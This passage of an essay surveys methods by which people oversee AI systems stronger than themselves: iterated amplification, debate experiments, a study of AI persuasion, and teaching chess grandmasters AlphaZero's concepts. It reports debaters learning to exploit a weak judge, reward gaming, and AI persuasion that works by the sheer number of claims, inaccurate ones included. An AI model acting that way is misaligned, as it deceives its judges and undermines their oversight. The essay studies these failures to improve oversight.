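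Christiano suggests doing the same with judgement in general. Developers would start with a system A that answers questions roughly as a sensible person would. They would let it use many copies of itself to produce a better answer, and then train it to give that answer immediately:

Aₜ₊₁ = train(amplify(Aₜ))

Copies of A could amplify it by breaking a hard question into parts and answering each separately, or by continuing to work on a shared set of notes, which Christiano compares to thinking longer. To decide whether to approve a new medicine, for example, one copy could examine the trial's design, another the statistics and a third the side effects, and a fourth could weigh their answers against each other.

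Amplification is attractive because nobody has to write down a score for good judgement. Systems that learn from rewards need a reward function, and Christiano says it isn't clear where to get one that faithfully tracks what people care about. Amplification needs only a way to make a system more capable without changing what it is trying to do. Christiano doesn't think MCTS would serve this purpose if it pursued a simple goal in the real world, but he thinks "thinking longer" might, if the system's aims are good enough to begin with.

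His post gets one detail of AlphaGo Zero wrong by describing the amplifying step as MCTS plus a "rollout", a quick game played to the end to see who wins. Only earlier versions of AlphaGo used rollouts. AlphaGo Zero instead learned who wins from the results of its finished games against itself.

Amplification has no equivalent of those finished games. As one reader commented under the post, somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random, so training always gets a signal that doesn't depend on the players' opinions. In a chain of human-like judgements, if the copies all accept a bad argument about the medicine, nothing in the process shows that they are wrong. Someone replying in the same discussion agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded, and more likely to be stable, than amplification in general. The chain does have a foundation, because a person eventually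 answers some small question without help, but the copies can still combine good answers incorrectly.

Yudkowsky raises the same problem in his exchange with Christiano. He imagines a network whose Go moves improve somewhat if it runs for longer. Developers could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, run that one for longer, and so on. If running longer eventually stops helping, this process can't make the program any stronger, and without an outside measure of winning, the failure would go undetected. Amplification therefore works only if the judgement it starts from would become very good with unlimited time. Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he believes that people would eventually reach good enough answers.

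A second objection in the MIRI exchange is that a system made of well-meaning parts may not be well-meaning as a whole. If thousands of people each spent one day on a small piece of a problem, perhaps none of them would understand the overall plan, and their good intentions couldn't guide a plan they didn't understand. Yudkowsky asks how people who have just learned algebra could jointly invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced way to train neural networks that has no everyday analogy.

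Christiano replies that he doesn't assume good parts make a good whole. He wants to combine them in ways that add ability without creating a process that pursues some other goal. He thinks the real disagreement is whether hard thinking can be divided into small pieces, and he hopes to settle it by experiment.

Amplification would be safer if A imitated a trustworthy person exactly, but Yudkowsky argues that exact imitation is harder than outperforming the person. For example, it would be easier to build a program that could beat Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master, than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from Shusaku's. Christiano also considers perfect imitation implausible. He would rely partly on a smarter overseer with some insight into how the weaker system reached its answer.

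Yudkowsky is right that AlphaGo Zero's success is little evidence that amplification works where no result can correct the system. But dividing a question into parts sometimes allows an outside check on some of them. For example, a computer can recalculate a medical trial's statistics, even though it can't determine how many side effects are acceptable. Amplification is therefore more promising for questions that consist mostly of checkable parts.

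### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Each system has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes. In Go, for instance, a judge who can't tell whether a ring of stones is safe may still be able to follow one sequence of moves in which an opponent captures it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. In the comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, and participants could ask it questions.

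| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate raised people's accuracy from below the 50% expected from guessing to only a little above it. Their initial accuracy was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic. After the debate, more than four in ten still chose the false statement. A weighted vote among several judges gave the best result for people.

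Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their data don't support this. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, with a p-value of 1.0, so the rise could easily be chance. When similar AI judges discussed their answers in groups, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

Researchers can more easily see why debate sometimes fails if they use tasks where a computer can check who was right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers scored the judges separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two scores, so a judge couldn't do well by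 approving everything.

With three of the five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher after a debate than after hearing only the proposer. With the other two, debate made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The scores rose mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Judges may also find it harder to check claims about questions that no program can settle.

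Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other settings in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. For a given difference in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it became less likely to succeed in all four settings as that difference grew.

Developers could use debate to train systems as well as to judge them, but training gives the debaters an incentive to exploit the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues found in 2026 that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Also in 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that training through debate led to less gaming of the reward than a standard method in which an AI provides the feedback.

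### How easily people can be persuaded

Human judges are vulnerable to persuasion too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. AI systems shifted their views by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. After the debaters had practised against the AI that beat them, it still led by 4.1 points.

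The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. The AI increased donations, relative to what people gave after an unrelated conversation, by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

The AI seems to have won by giving more information. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the total number of claims was a better predictor of a conversation's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the participant's sense that the persuader had lied was only 0.05.

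These experiments measured how much people's political opinions changed, not whether people reached the right answer, and no opponent challenged the AI. They are therefore closer to the single adviser in Carro and colleagues' study, who didn't make people more accurate, than to a debate. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that doesn't help a judge who has to approve a decision the same day.

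The results of Hackenburg and colleagues are a reason to be careful about how people judge a debate. If a judge is persuaded by the number of claims and can't tell which are false, two AI debaters may both flood the judge with claims, and arguing for the truth gives neither an advantage. Short turns, like the 100-word limit that Carro and colleagues used, should reduce this problem. Giving the judge time and tools to check individual claims would address it more directly.

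### Teaching the judges

Judges would depend less on the machine's arguments if they could learn some of the ideas it uses. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach four chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero that were apparently new to human players.

The researchers represented a chess concept as a direction in AlphaZero's network, meaning a list of numbers v that marks a pattern in the network's internal activity. They looked for directions that distinguished the plans AlphaZero's search preferred. To keep each concept as simple as possible, they chose the v that solved

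minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the conditions that define the concept

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Minimising this sum tends to set most of them to zero. The researchers kept only concepts that another AI could learn from examples and that contained information missing from human games.

They then found positions that illustrated each concept. The grandmasters chose moves in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same positions, and then chose moves in new ones.

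| Grandmaster | AlphaZero's move chosen before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the tests were small. The percentages are consistent with 12 positions per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, in which case the fourth improved by only one position. No comparison group of grandmasters took both tests without the lesson, so easier positions in the second test could explain part of the improvement.

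The players' comments are better evidence that they learned something. In one position, a grandmaster had developed a bishop, whereas AlphaZero moved the bishop to provoke a pawn advance and then retreated. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster could explain how the pawn's new position helped White. The same player found none of AlphaZero's moves in four positions illustrating this concept before the lesson, but two out of four afterwards. Teaching failed for another concept, which involved valuing space above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected it in a similar position afterwards.

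Schut and colleagues count a move as correct if AlphaZero chose it, so their scores have the same weakness as grading Go professionals by KataGo. A grandmaster who learned a mistake from AlphaZero would gain a point. This kind of teaching can make people better judges only if they also learn to recognise when the machine is wrong. Chess players can test a new idea by using it in games.

AI safety researchers have discussed the far more ambitious goal of knowing everything the best Go program has learned about Go. Someone who succeeded could predict, without running the program, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent mirroring its moves. They could also write a new program that played the same way without copying the numbers in the old one's network.

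It may be impossible for one person to learn what a Go program knows. Part of the program's skill could be adding up 20,000 features of the board with the right weights, and there may be no shorter explanation of why those weights work. Chess endgame tables, which list the result of every position with a few pieces left, present a similar problem. A person can understand how a computer produced a table without being able to play from it. It also isn't clear what it means for a Go program to "know" something.

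A more realistic goal is a tool that could correctly answer any question about the program's play. It would have to give the program's real reasons for a move. If it only showed a few continuations in which the move worked well, it could convince a judge without explaining why the program chose the move, and it could just as easily convince a judge that a bad move was good.

KataGo's mistake about the ring would have been a good test of such a tool. A judge who could have checked which groups KataGo rated as safe, and why, might have found the mistake before anyone trained a program to exploit it.
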